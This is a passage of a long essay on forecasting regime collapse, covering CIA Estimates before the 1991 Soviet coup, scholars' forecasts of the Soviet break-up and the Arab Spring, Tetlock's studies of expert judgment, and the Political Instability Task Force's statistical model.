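Two months later the agencies issued a joint Estimate covering the next two years. They admitted that they had underestimated how quickly the turmoil would develop, and they expected more of it. But they called Gorbachev's position "relatively secure" for the whole period. He had just removed five opponents and doubters from the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and had gained a second power base as head of the new legislature. Most analysts thought he would continue his reforms without mass repression, and considered a harsh crackdown less likely. A separate box listed outcomes that the agencies considered "far less likely", including a social revolution in which many republics might break away and a coup to restore something like Stalinism.

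In the Estimate, the agencies described Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, as Gorbachev's political ally and an outspoken advocate of reform. They counted Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, among the officers "more personally beholden" to Gorbachev. Both men helped lead the coup against him 21 months later. Either they had been falsifying their preferences in 1989 or they changed their minds as the country broke up. Either way, their public support for Gorbachev was a poor guide to what they would do.

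One senior official objected. The CIA's Deputy Director for Intelligence, who was in charge of all the agency's analysis, thought his colleagues had underestimated how much would change. He saw a significant chance that Gorbachev would "progressively lose control of events" within the two years, and he expected Gorbachev's political strength to erode. This was the best forecast in the document, and it was easy to find because it had its own heading in the key judgements at the front.

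The difference between the office paper and the Estimate affects how much credit the agencies deserve. Berkowitz argues that by spring 1989 the intelligence community was telling US leaders that a catastrophic end to the regime was possible. As evidence he quotes the warning about a coup, legal removal or assassination, which he attributes to "the 1989 NIE". That sentence comes from Hodnett's September paper, which was not an Estimate, and does not appear in the November Estimate. Berkowitz's footnote cites a different CIA paper that was not an Estimate either, a memorandum of April 1989 supposedly reprinted in Fischer's collection, but the collection's list of contents does not include it.

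The plainest coup warning of 1989 came from one analyst, in a paper that the CIA labelled speculative. The Estimate, which gave the agreed view, mentioned a coup as a remote possibility. It also warned that hardliners would almost certainly try to oust Gorbachev if Eastern Europe spiralled out of control and he refused to send troops. A policymaker who read only the Estimate would reasonably have concluded that Gorbachev was safe until late 1991.

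### Odds for 1991

The Estimate of November 1990 covered a single year, and this time the agencies gave rough odds. They began by admitting they had overestimated Moscow's ability to contain the republics and underestimated the challenge to Communist rule. They also wrote that they were less certain about the future of the Soviet system than at any time in 40 years.

| Scenario for the year to November 1991 | Stated chance | Outcome |
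|---|---|---|
| Deterioration short of anarchy | Close to even | Happened, at least until August |
| Anarchy, including the break-up of the union | 1 in 5 or less | The centre lost most of its authority, but order did not break down everywhere |
| Military intervention in politics | 1 in 5 or less ("much lower" for a coup) | Happened, as a failed coup |
| Progress towards a new system outpaces the breakdown of the old | 1 in 5 or less | Arguable |

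The scenarios overlap, so the odds need not add up to 100%, and whether two of them happened is a matter of opinion. Military intervention is easier to score. The 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64. If "much lower" meant about 5%, the coup forecast scores 0.90, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. However, one year's outcomes aren't enough to show that the odds were wrong.

The analysts doubted that a coup would happen because they thought plotters would find it hard to coordinate many units in secret, the armed forces were politically divided, senior officers had professional inhibitions, and the public might resist on a large scale. These obstacles were real, and divided troops and public resistance did help defeat the coup. But they were mostly reasons to expect a coup to fail, and desperate people may still attempt one, especially if they expect to lose everything by waiting.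 The failed attempt was enough to end the Soviet Union.

The agencies also made several plain predictions for the year. They expected Gorbachev still to be president at the end of it, and he was, though he left office less than two months later. They doubted that he and the republics could conclude a new union treaty, and they were right. They thought no republic was likely to become officially independent, but Moscow recognized the independence of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in September 1991.

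The previous month's Estimate on Yugoslavia shows that analysts could get a blunt forecast of dissolution approved when they believed it. In the Soviet case, they wrote that the union "as we have known it is finished", but they expected a looser union within the year.

### The last warnings

On 25 April 1991 the Office of Soviet Analysis sent the White House a memorandum, "The Soviet Cauldron", with the most detailed description of the coup found in the released documents of this series. CIA analysts reported that leaders of the army, the police and the KGB were preparing for a broad use of force in politics. They cited speeches by Kryuchkov, orders by Yazov, the removal of democratically minded officers from key posts, and the smooth deployment of some 50,000 troops to Moscow on 28 March, which suggested that a command structure was in place.

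The analysts thought a coup attempt would probably begin in Moscow with the arrest or murder of Boris Yeltsin, the leader of the Russian republic, and the seizure of the media. A committee of national salvation, probably under a less tarnished name, would then promise tough but temporary measures. They doubted that the coup would succeed even in the short term, because the plotters could rely on only a limited number of troops. In August, a "State Committee on the State of Emergency" did much of what they had described, though it failed to arrest Yeltsin.

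The memorandum gave the White House nearly four months' warning. However, it gave no odds or date, and it listed a coup as one of several "explosive events," along with riots, mass strikes and the death of a leader. The analysts were also much too cautious about the longer term. They expected the Soviet Union to split into some independent states and a confederation of the remaining republics by the end of the decade, if not earlier. The union broke up within eight months of the memorandum, and no such confederation held the remaining republics together.

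In June 1991 the agencies agreed on an Estimate for the next five years and wrote that "the USSR in its present form will not exist five years from now". The forecast came true six months later. The agencies described their approach as more speculative and less predictive than before, and concentrated on what each possible future would mean for the West instead of how likely it was. Fischer notes that the Estimates of these years often forecast the right event but placed it too late.

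The last warning came on Saturday 17 August 1991, the day before the plotters moved against Gorbachev. Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, handed President George H. W. Bush the President's Daily Brief, the CIA's morning report. The analysts argued that the hardliners faced a deadline of 20 August, when the union treaty was due to be signed, because the changes would be much harder to reverse afterwards. "The danger is growing that hardliners will precipitate large-scale violence", they wrote, and they described preparations for an attempt to seize power. Bush asked whether he should take this seriously, and Gates said yes.

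In their memoirs, Gates and Bush agree on nearly all of this but disagree about whether it was a warning. Gates thinks it was, because the CIA had worked out in advance what would push the hardliners to act and then reported that those conditions were in place. Bush recalls that they had "no specific information on what might happen or when". Berkowitz thinks only someone inside the plot could have supplied that information, and observes that even Gorbachev didn't have it.

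Hindsight may have shaped Gates's account. He remembers the brief as warning of a "strong chance" that the hardliners would act within days, but the sentence he quotes from it refers to a growing danger and gives no date. Bush remembers being told that the hardliners "might feel compelled to act". Still, the brief tied the danger to a deadline three days away, which is about as much as analysts can do without a source among the plotters. In July, Gorbachev himself had dismissed rumours of a coup.

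### Failure or success?

The view that US intelligence had failed took hold before most of these documents were public. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA from 1977 to 1981, wrote in 1991 of "the enormity of this failure" to forecast the scale of the Soviet crisis. He acknowledged that individual analysts might have seen more, but argued that the bureaucracy filtered out their ideas and that only the agencies' corporate view, which "missed by a mile", reached the president. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan quoted Turner for more than a decade and in 1995 introduced a bill to abolish the CIA. He accused the agency of telling presidents for 30 years that the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one, and of making the Soviet economy look about three times its real size.

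In 1995, Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson reached the opposite verdict, judging the agencies' performance "generally good and sometimes outstanding". Richelson, a researcher, had obtained many of the documents through freedom of information requests, and the two also interviewed most of the officials who had worked on the analysis and several of its readers in the White House. Berkowitz, who began his career at the CIA, later noted that he could find no occasion on which Moynihan had quoted an intelligence document.

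Moynihan was mostly wrong about the economy. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) shows that Western experts widely understood by the mid-1960s that Soviet growth was slowing. The CIA's leading specialist called the slowdown "a well-known story" in 1966, and the agency's later figures showed growth falling further in each half of the 1970s and again in the early 1980s. Moynihan's description is much truer of the late 1950s, when CIA director Allen Dulles warned Congress that Soviet industry might grow by 8 or 9% a year for another decade.

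The CIA's figures were still too high. In the early 1980s the agency put Soviet growth at about 2% a year, when according to Berkowitz there was essentially none. Over five years, that error would make the economy look about 10% too large. It would take about 55 years to produce the threefold exaggeration that Moynihan alleged, so any exaggeration that large must have come mainly from how the CIA measured the economy's size rather than its growth.

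Turner's complaint was also narrower than people who quote him usually suggest. He wrote that he never heard from the agencies that many Soviet citizens recognized a systemic economic problem. The CIA's July 1977 report, issued while he was director, described the problem, but he could have read it without learning what Soviet economists thought.

Berkowitz's framework, which divides the analysts' task into three horizons, helps explain why the two sides don't address each other's arguments. Five to ten years before the collapse, analysts had to notice that the economy was slowing and explain why it would be hard to revive, so that the United States had time to change its strategy. One to five years before, they had to identify trends that could end in a crisis and compare the likelihood of different outcomes, so that a president could adjust within a term. In the final year, they had to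 specify the steps that would lead to collapse and report when the Soviet Union had taken them.

Moynihan's main charge concerns the agencies' longest-range forecasts, which were good. By 1977 the agencies had a sound account of the Soviet Union's economic weakness, and both Carter's and Reagan's national security directives reflected it. But Turner and Moynihan complained that nobody foresaw the scale of the crisis, and correct reports of slow growth don't show that anyone did.

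The agencies did worst at forecasting one to five years ahead, when a warning would have been most useful. In 1985 they ruled out a challenge to the Kremlin's political control, and in November 1989 they told the president that Gorbachev was fairly secure. Hodnett and the Deputy Director for Intelligence did better, which partly supports Turner's point about the corporate view, although nobody filtered out the deputy director's dissent. Berkowitz's example of a real failure is the CIA's assessment in August 1978, six months before the shah fell, that Iran was not even in a "pre-revolutionary" state. The 1985 Estimate was the same kind of mistake, made years before the collapse instead of months.

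The intelligence agencies generally performed well in the final year. In November 1990 they either underestimated the odds of a coup or were unlucky, but by April 1991 the CIA had described the plot in outline, and in June the agencies agreed that the state would not last in its present form. The August brief left enough time to prepare a statement or a telephone call, but hardly enough to develop a new policy.

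A fair assessment must also count the collapses that the agencies predicted but that didn't happen on time. In March 1988 they wrote that Najibullah's Soviet-backed government in Afghanistan would not survive the completion of the Soviet withdrawal. In November 1989, nine months after the last troops had left, they admitted the mistake in a footnote and predicted that he would last at least another year. Fischer adds that their direst predictions for the Soviet Union, of widespread famine and civil war, also proved wrong. He selected the documents for the CIA, which had an interest in how its record was judged, but the collection includes enough embarrassing ones to suggest that he did not pick only successes.

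### Why officials felt unwarned

Many officials who had read these documents at the time later believed that nobody had warned them. Berkowitz gives several reasons. The documents stayed secret for years, so nobody could cite them when Turner's article appeared. The Soviet Union had also looked strong in the 1970s, with more long-range missiles than the United States and new allies in Africa and Asia. American officials did little to challenge that impression in public.

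Berkowitz's main explanation is that the Bush administration had already committed itself to Gorbachev. In September 1989 Bush signed a directive that aimed to change Soviet behaviour through cooperation and disclaimed any wish to destabilize the country. This policy depended on there still being a Soviet leadership to cooperate with. On 19 August 1991, during the coup, Bush wrote in his diary that events "totally" vindicated the decision to stay with Gorbachev, because a switch to Yeltsin would have provoked a worse crackdown. If he believed that, a more precise warning would probably not have changed his policy. Berkowitz concludes that the administration was surprised by the consequences of its own choice, and that officials secretly want intelligence to make decisions for them.

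This defense of the analysts is partly right but too generous. In the 21 months before the coup, Bush's officials received one Estimate in which the agencies called Gorbachev relatively secure and another in which they put the chance of a coup well below one in five. The agencies had agreed on both texts, which were written for the president and his senior advisers. The sharper warnings came from a single CIA office, and the last arrived the day before the coup. Officials who remembered the Estimates better than that office's papers therefore had some reason to be surprised.

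## What scholars expected of the Soviet Union and the Arab states

University specialists had some advantages over the CIA's analysts. They could spend a whole career on one country, and they didn't have to agree on wording with the navy and the air force. But nobody required them to make forecasts, and most never estimated how likely a government was to fall, or when, so readers usually have to infer what they expected from what they chose to explain.

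### Two pictures of a lasting Soviet Union

Before 1989, most Western political scientists held one of two views of the Soviet Union, as Marc Howard and Meir Walters describe in *Explaining the Unexpected* (2014). Some saw a totalitarian state whose ruling party controlled so much that no opposition could organize. Others saw a modernizing society that education, cities and a complex economy would slowly push towards "convergence" with the West.

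Scholars who saw the Soviet Union as totalitarian expected little change, and those who saw it as modernizing expected it to evolve. Neither group had much reason to study what ordinary Lithuanians or Georgians might do if they stopped fearing Moscow. Both put elite politics ahead of mass politics, according to a summary of the article in the National Endowment for Democracy's *Worth Reading* (2014). *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?* similarly concludes that scholars had many theories of the Soviet Union, but nearly all implied that the system would outlast its problems.

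For a while, the expectation that the Soviet system would evolve seemed correct. Mikhail Gorbachev's early reforms were roughly what a believer in modernization would have predicted, and they went further than most people expected. In the *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* published by Effective Altruism, Tetlock recalls that American conservatives in the early 1980s thought the Soviet system would reproduce itself indefinitely, while liberals feared that President Reagan was driving it back towards Stalinism. Neither side foresaw a radical reformer. Scholars who had expected reform were still wrong to assume that the state would survive it.

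In 1969 Zbigniew Brzezinski, later President Carter's national security adviser, edited a volume of 14 essays on the Soviet future, six of which treated collapse as a serious but not immediate possibility. Twenty years later, in *The Grand Failure*, he listed five possible outcomes and judged collapse much less likely than renewed stagnation. He also thought it slightly more likely than not that some form of communism would still exist in the Soviet Union in 2017. Brzezinski was among the Soviet system's harshest critics, so sympathy for it can't explain his error.

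### Four forecasts of a break-up

A few writers forecast that the Soviet Union would break up. The best known is Andrei Amalrik, a dissident historian who wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in Moscow in 1969. He thought the government was too isolated from its own people and the outside world to reform. He expected a long war with China to exhaust it, and the non-Russian peoples to then break away, beginning in the Baltic, the Caucasus and Ukraine. He predicted this would happen between 1980 and 1985.

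Amalrik was right about who would leave first, but the war he predicted with China never came, and his date was at least six years too early. In 1984 KGB officers laughed at his forecast in front of Natan Sharansky, a dissident they were holding in prison, and told him that Amalrik was long dead and they were still there.

Emmanuel Todd, a French historian and demographer, was 25 when he published *La chute finale* in 1976. He noticed that Soviet infant mortality was rising, which almost never happens in an industrial country at peace. From this, along with suicide rates, falling birth rates and trade figures, he concluded that the economy was stagnating and falling behind even its East European satellites. He predicted that badly executed reforms would then lead the non-Russian republics to secede within 10, 20 or 30 years. The Soviet Union ended 15 years later, and Todd's mechanism is the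 closest of the four to what happened. Demographers later attributed part of the rise in infant deaths to better record-keeping in Central Asia, so his most famous statistic was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse also started from demography. In *L'Empire éclaté* (1978) she argued that the Muslim peoples of the south were growing quickly while the Russians who ran the state were not, and that this would fatally strain its legitimacy. She gave no year for a break-up. The union did split along national lines, but the Muslim republics she had singled out did not lead the way. In March 1991 more than 90% of voters in each of the Central Asian republics chose to keep the union, and that December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus dissolved it.

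*Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit* (1999) points out that forecasting the Soviet future depended on understanding both world politics and the country's domestic system. The American sociologist Randall Collins worked mainly from world politics. In a paper he presented in 1980, he argued that states with enemies on only one side tend to expand until they have enemies on several sides and distant territory to defend. The cost of defending that territory then strains the state and divides its elite.

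Collins thought the Soviet Union had reached that point, since Western Europe, the United States, China and Japan together had more resources than it did. He expected it to lose Eastern Europe and then its own republics over a period of decades, though he named no year. The losses came in that order but much sooner than he expected. The heavy burden of Soviet military spending also fits his account.

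All four writers took the non-Russian republics seriously, which most Sovietologists did not. But other people who predicted a Soviet collapse were wrong. The French author Michel Garder wrote in a 1965 book that the regime would collapse by 1970. Frederick Barghoorn, a Yale professor who reviewed the book, rightly called it "the latest in a long line of apocalyptic predictions". An earlier one came from the US War Department, which in the summer of 1941 expected Germany to conquer the Soviet Union within one to three months.

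A nearly correct date proves little either. In 1972 Sun Myung Moon, the founder of the Unification Church, told his followers that communism could last about 60 years before declining and would be ruined in its 70th. Counting from 1917, that gives 1987, which is closer to the actual Soviet collapse than any year in Amalrik's range.

Collins's theory is the easiest of the four to test because it covers states in general, so others can apply it to empires that survived. Todd's indicators could also be checked elsewhere. Someone who had read all four books in 1980 would have had good reason to raise their estimate of the odds of a break-up along national lines within a generation, but little reason to expect it in 1991 rather than 2010.

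### The Arab uprisings

By 2010, specialists on the Middle East had spent years studying why Arab autocracies lasted. Dictatorships had fallen in Eastern Europe, Latin America and much of Asia, but Muammar al-Qaddafi had ruled Libya since 1969, the Assad family had ruled Syria since 1970, and Hosni Mubarak had ruled Egypt since 1981.

*Freedom's ride* (Cook, 2017) describes a meeting that a consulting firm near Washington held on 13 December 2010, where US intelligence analysts and about half a dozen outside experts discussed the region's future. The intelligence officials had become worried about instability and wanted an independent check. The outside experts reassured them that political stability would continue "for the foreseeable future". They thought the only likely big change was the death of a leader, probably Mubarak, followed by a smooth succession. Four days later Mohammed Bouazizi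 set himself on fire in Tunisia, and before the end of February the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt had both fallen from power.

In *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring*, published that summer, the political scientist Gregory Gause explained what he and his colleagues had got wrong. In 2005 he had advised the United States not to press for democracy in Arab countries, partly because he considered its autocratic allies stable. He now called that judgement "spectacularly wrong". He and his colleagues had known that the governments were deeply unpopular and that Arabs wanted to vote. They had attributed the stability to loyal security forces and state control of the economy, and had misjudged both.

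Most specialists assumed that Arab armies would never break with their rulers. Many presidents had been officers, and armies had helped governments win civil wars and crush revolts. Scholars had made the military a central topic in the 1950s and 1960s, when coups were common, but lost interest as the coups stopped. In 2011 the armies of Tunisia and Egypt sided with the protesters, those of Libya and Yemen split, and Bahrain's army defended the monarchy.

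Gause suggested afterwards that professional armies in fairly homogeneous societies could safely abandon a ruler, whereas officers from a favoured minority would expect to fall with him. He could fit that explanation to the cases he already knew, but he also named Syria as a test, writing that Assad would probably survive if the minorities in the officer corps stayed loyal. Most of them did, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

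The economic part of the theory did better. Of the seven major Arab oil exporters Gause listed, only Libya faced a serious challenge. The others could buy off discontent, and Saudi Arabia alone announced more than $100 billion in new spending. The theory did worse in countries without much oil, where some scholars had expected privatization and growth to win new supporters for the government. In Egypt and Tunisia, the reforms enriched the presidents' relatives and friends, but these tycoons could not keep the presidents in power. Some of the educated professionals who had benefited from growth helped lead the revolts.

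Economists were no better prepared for the Arab Spring. According to the Economic Research Forum's *Why economists missed the Arab Spring*, the region's economies had grown by 4 to 5% a year in the previous decade, poverty was falling in Tunisia and measured inequality was falling in Egypt. Youth unemployment was very high, but it had been high for years. The article suggests that prosperity may encourage revolt by giving people time to notice the freedoms they lack, or that revolts come when a long improvement suddenly reverses. Hardship can also cause revolts, so an economist could explain almost any revolution afterwards with one of these theories, but a forecaster needs to know beforehand which one applies.

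Specialists also underestimated how easily protest would spread from one Arab country to another. Many, including Gause, believed that a common Arab identity had stopped mattering much in politics after Israel defeated the Arab states in 1967. Arab activists had followed Iran's protests closely in 2009 without copying them, yet within weeks of the Tunisian revolt people were marching in Egypt, Yemen, Bahrain and elsewhere.

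Forecasting each country separately can badly underestimate the chance that several rulers will fall in the same year. Suppose each of 20 Arab states has a 2% chance of losing its ruler to an uprising in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that four or more lose their rulers in the same year is then about 1 in 1,700. In 2011 the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya fell, and Yemen's president signed an agreement to give up office. Because the uprisings were not independent, a scholar could have estimated each country's average risk perfectly and still have dismissed what happened as nearly impossible.

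### Did the field ask the wrong question?

Howard and Walters argue that political scientists were badly prepared to explain the revolutions of 1989 and 2011. They don't blame scholars for failing to predict them, because they consider revolutions too extraordinary to predict. In both cases, they argue, the discipline had measured a region against Western democracy and asked why it fell short. Scholars therefore saw strikes, street politics and everyday defiance as marginal unless they seemed likely to change the type of government.

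Marc Lynch, who studies Arab media and politics, answered in *Explaining the Arab uprisings* (2014) that his colleagues had studied popular mobilization all along. They had written on Islamist parties, satellite television, Cairo's poor neighbourhoods and political symbolism in Syria, and nobody who worked on Egypt in the 2000s could have missed the protests and strikes. Ellen Lust, whom Lynch quotes, complained that Howard and Walters had dismissed the work of 87 scholars in two sentences. Lynch agreed that the timing and impact of the uprisings had surprised most of the field, but he thought the mistake was to overestimate how much pressure the governments could withstand.

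Howard and Walters replied that the field was diverse but still had theoretical blind spots. Lynch is more convincing about what scholars studied, but in defending them he concedes the main point about forecasting. Specialists knew that people were angry and increasingly willing to protest, but they had no good estimate of what the soldiers would do, and according to Gause, few had been trying to make one.

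Lynch also has a plausible explanation for the error. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Middle East specialists wrote a great deal about democratic transitions that never arrived. After critics pointed this out, they began studying why autocracy endured. Their earlier false alarms had taught them to expect stability, and they firmly expected it by the time they were proved wrong.

Scholars made similar mistakes after 2011. In *Reflections on the Arab uprisings*, written in late 2014, Lynch reports that he and his colleagues had paid too much attention to activists and too little to autocrats, had underrated the risk of state failure, and had assumed that a second wave of uprisings would come. He warned that the gloom of 2014 might be as exaggerated as the earlier hope. A second wave came in 2019, when mass protests and then the army forced out the presidents of Algeria and Sudan.

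Most Arab governments survived 2011, as Lynch and Eva Bellin, another respondent, stressed. A forecast of "no change" would have been right for 16 of the 20 countries but useless to anyone deciding how to deal with Egypt.

### The food-price warning

One group claimed to have warned of the unrest in time. On 13 December 2010, the same day as the meeting that Cook describes, researchers led by the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam at the New England Complex Systems Institute sent US officials a report that linked high food prices to a risk of unrest and political instability. *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East*, published by Marco Lagi, Karla Bertrand and Bar-Yam in August 2011, compared the dates of food riots and uprisings with the Food Price Index, a monthly measure of world prices compiled by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Unrest clustered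 in 2008 and in 2010–11, when the index was above about 210, and the paper proposed that level as a threshold above which protests become likely.

The December report counts as a warning because it reached officials before Bouazizi's death, but it described a general danger and did not forecast that particular governments would fall by a particular date. The numerical threshold came eight months later, and the researchers had derived it partly from the uprisings it was supposed to explain. The mechanism also has a gap, because many Arab governments subsidized bread, so their citizens did not pay the world price.

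Later prices offer a fairer test. The UN agency has since rescaled its index, so 210 on the old scale is roughly 120 on the new one. The index passed that level in the spring of 2021 and reached a record of about 160 in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. People in many countries protested about the cost of food and fuel, and in July 2022 Sri Lanka's president fled after his country ran out of foreign currency to pay for imports. But no uprising overthrew an Arab ruler in 2021 or 2022, even though several Arab countries depended heavily on Russian and Ukrainian wheat.

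The threshold did fairly well at forecasting protests somewhere in the world, although those are likely in most years. As a forecast of collapsing Arab governments, it was right in 2011 and wrong in 2008 and in 2021–22. A world price index has the same value for every country in a given month, so it can't rank Egypt above Norway, and its AUC across countries in that month is exactly 50%. It might still help predict when a crisis will come in a country that other evidence already shows is at risk, such as a poor one that imports most of its grain and can no longer afford its subsidies.

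### How experts explained their errors

All these judgements depend on finding statements in old books and articles that are clear enough to score. Tetlock avoided the problem by asking experts for probabilities in advance. In 1988 he asked specialists on the Soviet Union to forecast how firmly the Communist Party would be in control five years later. After the deadline, he went back to those who had been wrong.

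Few of the experts who had been wrong thought the outcome counted much against their view of the Soviet Union, Tetlock reported in a 1998 article subtitled *I was not almost wrong but I was almost right*. Some who had expected the Communist Party to keep power argued that the coup of August 1991 would have succeeded if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk, or if officers had obeyed orders to fire on civilians. Other experts whose forecasts failed said that a shock from outside their field had intervened, that they were right about everything except the timing, or that overestimating a dangerous opponent had been the safer mistake.

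Some of these defences are reasonable. The coup might well have succeeded, and an unlikely event can follow a good forecast. But the experts used them selectively, since those whose forecasts had come true seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. In a related 1999 article, Tetlock reported that experts who were at least 80% confident in a forecast were right only about 45% of the time. Most questions had three possible outcomes, so this was a little better than the one in three expected by chance.

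### What *Expert Political Judgment* found

Tetlock's main study, published as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, covered 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They answered about 27,000 questions between the 1980s and 2003. For a typical question, they gave separate probabilities that something, such as a country's growth or a ruling party's strength, would increase, decrease or stay about the same.

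In their later paper, Tetlock and colleagues recall that experts forecasting in their own field had trouble beating experts from other fields. The experts also struggled to beat the base rate, at least for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues say the book did not prove that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though journalists often summarized it that way.

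How forecasters reasoned predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog", for someone who explains most things with one big idea, and "fox", for someone who draws on many ideas and doubts all of them. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty. Experts whom the media often consulted tended to be less accurate than obscure ones.

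Todd, Carrère d'Encausse and Collins each reasoned from a strong central idea, as hedgehogs do. Hedgehogs make more extreme forecasts, so they sometimes predict a dramatic change that foxes, who are more cautious, miss, but they also raise many more false alarms. This makes the four Soviet forecasts harder to interpret. A government that listened only to foxes would be better informed in most years, but it might be slower to consider that a superpower could dissolve.

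### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Most of the questions in *Expert Political Judgment* covered five years or less. Tetlock had also collected some 25-year forecasts, which nobody could fully score until 2022. In 1988 he asked 13 people which of 21 candidates would openly declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the nuclear question, again about 21 candidates, and added 40 questions on whether a region would secede or a border would move.

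Of the 13, four counted as specialists on nuclear weapons. Of the 34, 11 counted as specialists on nuclear weapons and nine as specialists on secession and border disputes. On each topic, the others were well-educated generalists. The table compares both groups with two simple rules, "no change" and the base rate. No forecaster could have known the base rate in advance.

| | Nuclear weapons | Secession and borders |
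|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 5 of 42 (12%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Average Brier score, generalists | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Always predict the base rate | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Always predict no change | 0.08 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists' average error was little more than half that of generalists. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

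Specialists predicted border changes no better than generalists. They gave an average probability of only 37% to the changes that occurred within 25 years, while generalists gave 41%. Both groups underestimated how often borders would change overall, but both clearly beat the two simple rules, so informed people could tell to some extent which borders were fragile.

The difference is likely because a country needs reactors or enrichment plants, engineers and a government decision before it can test a bomb. Specialists know what to look for, and much of what they look for takes years to build. Secession depends on many more people, on wars, and on what each side expects the other to do. The break-up of a state changes borders, so the discouraging result on border changes is more relevant to forecasting collapse.

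The nuclear result is also less secure than the scores suggest. Its five changes involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each counted twice, once for each year of the survey. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, although the forecasts for Pakistan over 10 and 25 years largely concern the same event. The answer scale had steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour.

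In both subjects, the average of many people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, and the gain was largest at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that disagreement between forecasts over such long periods is mostly random error, which averaging cancels out. Averaging would not cancel an error that everyone shared, such as the belief that Arab armies would stand by their rulers.

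Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and that a sceptic could call 1997 to 2022 a calm period. Similar 25-year forecasts made in 1967 would have covered the end of the Soviet Union and might have scored much worse.

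## Statistical models of coups, revolts and state failure

Each of Tetlock's forecasters had to decide how much weight to give an unpopular ruler or a war next door. A statistical model estimates those weights from past cases and applies them to every country. It covers Mali as thoroughly as Russia, and anyone can score its numerical forecasts.

The best-known model of this kind came from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group the CIA has funded since 1994. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reported that the model could distinguish countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead with over 80% accuracy.

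### How the Task Force built its model

The researchers defined instability broadly to include genocides, civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, and "adverse regime changes". The last category covers large shifts from democracy towards dictatorship, takeovers by radical revolutionaries (Iran in 1979), collapses of central authority (Somalia in the early 1990s) and contested break-ups such as those of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Peaceful transitions to democracy don't count, so the list omits East Germany in 1989. It does include long guerrilla wars, even if the government never came close to falling.

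The researchers found 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), a base rate of 1.9%. Because these events were so rare, they used a method from medical research on uncommon diseases and matched each country that became unstable with three randomly chosen countries from the same region that stayed stable. For an African country where instability began in 1969, the three matches were African countries that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and the researchers compared all four as they were in 1967. Without the matching, the model might have shown little more than that Africa was less stable than Western Europe. The final sample had 117 unstable cases and 351 stable ones, and the researchers drew the stable ones three times to check that the results held.

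They tested many possible inputs and kept four. The table shows how each one changes the odds of instability, which are the chance that instability begins divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Input | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
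| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (could be chance) |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low infant mortality (25th percentile) | 6.6 |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states | Conflict in fewer | 22 |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 |

Factionalism here means that polarized blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. The effects multiply, so a factional partial democracy that also discriminates against a minority has about 71 times the odds of an otherwise similar autocracy that doesn't. The estimates are rough, and the true figure for factionalism could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 101.

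Income inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity and oil exports did not improve the model once it included these four inputs. More complicated methods, including neural networks, did not do substantially better. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders identify factionalism partly by looking for low-level violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of unrest to the model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which suggests that factionalism does not just measure fighting that has already begun.

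### From 80% accuracy to one alarm in fourteen

To turn scores into yes-or-no predictions, the researchers chose a cut-off that made the error rates for troubled and stable cases about equal. In a typical run, the model correctly classified 80% of the troubled cases and 82% of the stable ones. About six in ten of its alarms were right, but only because the researchers had built a sample in which one case in four was troubled.

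They then tested the model worldwide. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they re-estimated the weights using only earlier data, ranked every eligible country, and checked what happened two years after the data they had used.

| Country-years, 1995–2004 | Instability began | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by risk | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| All others | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

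The model caught 18 of the 21 onsets, an even higher share than in the matched sample. But only 1 in 14 of its alarms was right, as expected when onsets are rare. Among the riskiest tenth of countries, 87% of cases became unstable in the matched sample, compared with about 11% in the worldwide test.

Some of the 233 false alarms were early warnings. If the model flagged a country every year from 1995 and instability began in 2000, the table counts one hit and several false alarms. An 11% yearly risk also adds up to about 45% over five years and 70% over ten, close to Goldstone and colleagues' separate estimates for countries that enter the riskiest tenth. The model is therefore good at identifying countries where instability is likely within a decade, but much worse at predicting the year.

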